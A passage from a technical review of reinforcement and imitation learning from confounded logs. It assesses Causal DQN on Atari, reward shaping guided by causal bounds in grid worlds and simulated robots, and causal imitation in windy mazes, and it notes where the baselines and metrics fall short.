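The other main approach assumes the worst about everything the log leaves open. In *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Li and colleagues give the value of an action a in state s as

Q(s, a) = P(a | s) × [r + γ × E(V(s′))] + (1 − P(a | s)) × [r_min + γ × V_min]

P(a | s) is how often the operators took the action in that state. The first bracket covers those cases and is the average logged reward r plus the discounted value of the next state. The second bracket covers the cases in which the operators did something else, and assumes that the action would have earned the lowest possible reward and led to the worst state. For a single decision this is the assumption-free bound, so unlike the robust equations with a Λ, it does not require a limit on what the operators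 knew. Over many steps, it does require the hidden facts to be memoryless.

If those conditions hold, the action's true value is at least Q. But in the restart log, choosing the action with the best worst case still means restarting every service, as with the earlier bounds.

Rearranging the equation shows why:

Q(s, a) = worst case + P(a | s) × (logged return − worst case)

The worst case is the same for every action in a given state, so the learner ranks actions by how often operators took them, multiplied by how far the logged result beats the worst case. When two actions are equally common, as in the restart log, the ranking depends only on the misleading logged risks. Otherwise, the more common action has a large advantage. Suppose that in 5% of cases engineers moved users to another machine before restarting, and this never failed. The equation would give this action a worst-case risk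 of 95%, and the learner would choose a bare restart instead. Such a learner can be far too cautious about a rare, harmless action while not being cautious enough about a common, dangerous one.

### Twelve Atari games

Li and colleagues created Causal DQN by building the equation into a deep Q-network (DQN), a type of learner that can learn to play Atari games from screen images. A strong demonstrator saw the full screen, while the learners saw it with parts masked. In Pong, the mask hid the opponent's paddle. The demonstrator tended to hit the ball to the centre only when the opponent was stuck in a corner, so centre shots looked better in the data than they were.

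On a scale where random play scored 0 and the demonstrator scored 1, Causal DQN averaged 1.04 across the twelve games and beat the demonstrator in seven. An ordinary DQN trained on the same demonstrator's play averaged 0.10, a version with memory averaged 0.09, and a DQN that learned by playing the games itself with the masked screen averaged 0.13. In Pong, Causal DQN won by 21 points, while the others lost by almost 21.

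Confounding can't easily explain a gap this large. In six of the games, the mask covered only the score and the remaining lives, which Li and colleagues say shouldn't be a major factor in how to play, so hiding them should do little harm. Yet in Breakout, one of those six, the ordinary DQN scored 1.2 and Causal DQN scored 131.2. A likelier cause is that an ordinary DQN overestimates the value of moves that the demonstrator rarely made, whereas the causal equation gives every such move a low value. A conservative offline learner would also avoid these overestimates, without any theory of confounding, but none was tested because all the baselines were versions of DQN.

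Plain copying of the demonstrator is another missing baseline. It matters because the causal equation favours the actions the demonstrator took most often. The reported scores for the DQN trained on its own interactions also come from only 1 million steps, although it usually began to improve after 3 million.

The theory assumes that the hidden variable is memoryless, but the opponent's paddle, which is hidden in this test, stays near its last position. The learner also drew fresh data from the demonstrator throughout training instead of using a fixed log. The detailed algorithm replaces some of the demonstrator's moves with random ones, which weakens the confounding.

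With a second, stronger demonstrator, Causal DQN averaged 0.55 and the baselines about 0, but some baselines beat it in two games, Boxing and Asterix. In Boxing it scored −16.9, worse than every other learner, because the mask hid the right half of the ring, where this demonstrator fought. When the researchers masked the left half instead, Causal DQN scored the full 100 points. In Asterix, where the demonstrator often had several good moves, Causal DQN scored 586 and the DQN with memory scored 662.

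Causal DQN is a good way to learn from a demonstrator who sees more than the learner, but the experiment doesn't show how much of Causal DQN's lead comes from handling confounding.

### Using the log only to guide exploration

A safer use for a confounded log is to let it suggest where to look, then learn the real values by trial. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data*, do this with the best-case version of the causal equation. It replaces the lowest reward and worst state with the highest reward and best state, which gives an upper bound φ(s) on the value of each state. With several logs, they take the lowest of the bounds. While the agent practises, it receives the reward

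r′ = r + φ(s′) − φ(s)

so it earns a bonus for moving to a more promising state. Over a whole episode the bonuses cancel, apart from a fixed amount that depends on the starting state. The best policy therefore stays the same, and a poor φ can slow the agent down but can't change which policy is best.

One example is a robot learning to walk, where the true value of being unstable is 5.0 and the true value of being stable is 5.5. A skilled demonstrator adjusted each step to a disturbance that the log leaves out, and ordinary learning from that log gives 10 for both states, as if stability didn't matter. A log from a clumsy demonstrator gives −23 for unstable and −42 for stable, so a robot guided by it would avoid being stable. Using both logs together gives causal bounds of 9.0 for unstable and 9.5 for stable. Both bounds are too high, but they differ by the correct amount, 0.5, and that difference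 guides the robot.

They also tested the method in grid worlds with wind and lava. One demonstrator could sense the wind and took a short route past the lava only when the air was still. The log doesn't include the wind, so the short route looks safe there, as restarts do in the engineers' log. Agents guided by the ordinary logged values kept trying the short route and did badly because of the wind. The agent guided by the causal bound settled much sooner on the long, safe route. In an empty grid with no lava, this agent did no better than those guided by the ordinary values.

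This is the closest match to the restart problem among these experiments, and the mechanism is convincing. Li and colleagues also prove that for some clearly poor actions, the guaranteed limit on total lost reward grows with H⁵ instead of H⁶, where H is the number of steps. But the agent still has to practise, and it touches lava while it learns. An operations team could let an agent make such mistakes only in a sandbox, which may not have the same hidden facts as the log.

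### Robots with missing sensors

*Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* extends the method to simulated robots with continuous movements. The logs came from policies with all their sensors, and the learners then practised with one or more readings removed. These are some of the average scores:

| Robot and missing reading | Practice only | Practice with memory | Guided by conservative values | Guided by causal bound |
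|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, thigh angle | 1,450 | 2,432 | 1,096 | 2,762 |
| Hopper, torso and all joint angles | 304 | 460 | 557 | 305 |
| Half-cheetah, front tip angle | 2,013 | 7,957 | 2,039 | 2,055 |
| Ant, forward speed | 3,084 | 994 | 2,792 | 3,389 |
| Ant, one rotation speed | 3,750 | 1,225 | 3,190 | 2,963 |

The best-known case is the Hopper task with the thigh angle hidden. Guidance from the causal bound nearly doubled the score reached by practice alone, while guidance from conservative Q-learning lowered it. However, scores varied widely between runs. With five runs each, the causal bound's lead over practice alone is about twice its standard error. Its lead over the learner with memory, which had three runs, is only about half its standard error.

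The causal bound had the highest average in eight of the 18 settings, and the learner with memory in five. When scores are scaled so that practice alone is 1, the learner with memory has the higher mean (1.93 against 1.29) because of a few very large wins. The causal bound has the higher median (1.09 against 0.89), so it is the more dependable choice, but it typically improves on practice alone by only about 9%.

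Confounding could affect only the learners that used logs, and the learner with memory used none. When it does well, as with the half-cheetah, it has probably inferred the missing reading from how the body moves, and the main obstacle there was lost information. Lost information also accounts for the drop in practice-only scores when a sensor is removed. A fair test of confounding would compare guidance from these logs with guidance from logs collected by policies that also lacked the sensor.

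The theory also fits less closely here than in the grid worlds. Movements are continuous, so any exact movement has probability zero, and the researchers use a probability density in place of P(a | s). They also search for the best next state only among nearby ones. The proof that the bound is valid doesn't cover these approximations.

### Imitators that trusted the compass

The most dramatic failures come from imitation. Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, had an expert steer a four-legged robot through a maze in a hidden wind. The expert knew which way the robot faced, but the imitator had only a compass reading, which depended on both the robot's direction and the wind. Hidden ground tremors disturbed the vibration sensor of a second robot, a humanoid.

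The compass has no influence on what happens next, but an imitator that uses it creates a false link between the expert's actions and the wind. The robot's direction affects both the expert's action and the compass, and the wind affects both the compass and the robot's progress. Direction and wind therefore become related once the compass reading is fixed. The causal imitators avoid this by using a causal graph to choose which readings to learn from, and here they leave out the compass. Making that choice over a thousand steps would be impractical, so Tagor and colleagues make it for a short window and reuse the answer at every step.

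They tested four standard imitation methods with and without this choice of inputs. Each range below covers the four methods:

| Maze | Expert's success | Ordinary imitators | Causal imitators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged, medium | 87.6% | 0% | 74.1% to 90.7% |
| Four-legged, large | 55.9% | 0% | 7.3% to 58.9% |
| Humanoid, medium | 33.8% | 0% to 5.4% | 0% to 24.7% |
| Humanoid, large | 7.0% | 0% to 5.0% | 0% to 8.0% |

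During training, while the wind followed the same pattern as in the demonstrations, the ordinary imitators did about as well as the causal ones, and sometimes better, because the compass was a useful clue. They did much worse when the researchers changed the wind. The experiment combines confounding with distribution shift, so it can't show that confounding alone would have caused the failure. But a test under the old conditions would have missed the problem, and teams that evaluate an agent on held-out parts of the same log run the same risk.

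The causal imitators also had a great deal of help, because they were given the correct graph, which in this case meant being told which sensor to ignore. A team with a restart log would have to know that a dashboard reading is misleading before it could do the same. Even with the graph, the choice of method mattered. One causal method's success rate fell from 74.1% in the medium maze to 7.3% in the large one, and it never succeeded with the humanoid. In the large humanoid maze, the expert rarely succeeded, and the simplest ordinary imitator, at 5%, was nearly as good. The two methods that held up best also practise in the environment, so a team that has only a log can't use them.

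### Scores that mix reward and harm

The results of all these experiments are measures of reward, regret or success at reaching a goal, with no separate count of safety violations. In the lava grids, touching lava subtracts 1 point and each step subtracts 0.1, so one accident lowers the score as much as ten extra steps, and readers can't tell from the regret curves how many accidents happened. The hospital reward does reflect a medical danger, but it too is reported as a single average.

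This matters because the policy with the higher reward can be the more dangerous one. Suppose a successful restart earns 1 point, a service that recovers without a restart earns 0.7 because recovery is slower, and a failure earns nothing. Restarting every service earns 0.795 points per alert, compared with about 0.65 for leaving them all alone, but it causes 205 failures in 1,000 cases instead of 75. A method that correctly maximised this reward would restart every service, even with a better correction for confounding.

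A learner's reward also doesn't show whether it estimated the risks correctly. Pessimistic learners often behaved well even when trained with deliberately wrong rewards, but a safety filter that compares a predicted risk with a 10% limit needs that prediction to be accurate. Researchers can easily check this in a simulator by imposing each action many times and comparing the failure rate with the prediction.

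The hidden variables in these tests are artificial as well. Researchers chose which pixels, sensors or columns to remove, and in the robot tests they based the choice partly on a statistical measure of each reading's link to later rewards. Because they knew what they had removed, they could build suitable controls and, in the imitation tests, supply the correct graph. The hospital records come closest to a real log, but the true outcomes of the new policies are unknown. A more useful test for safety models would use a service that a team can restart harmlessly. Engineers with real private knowledge would produce the log, and the team would then randomise restarts to measure how far each method's predicted risk is from the true risk.
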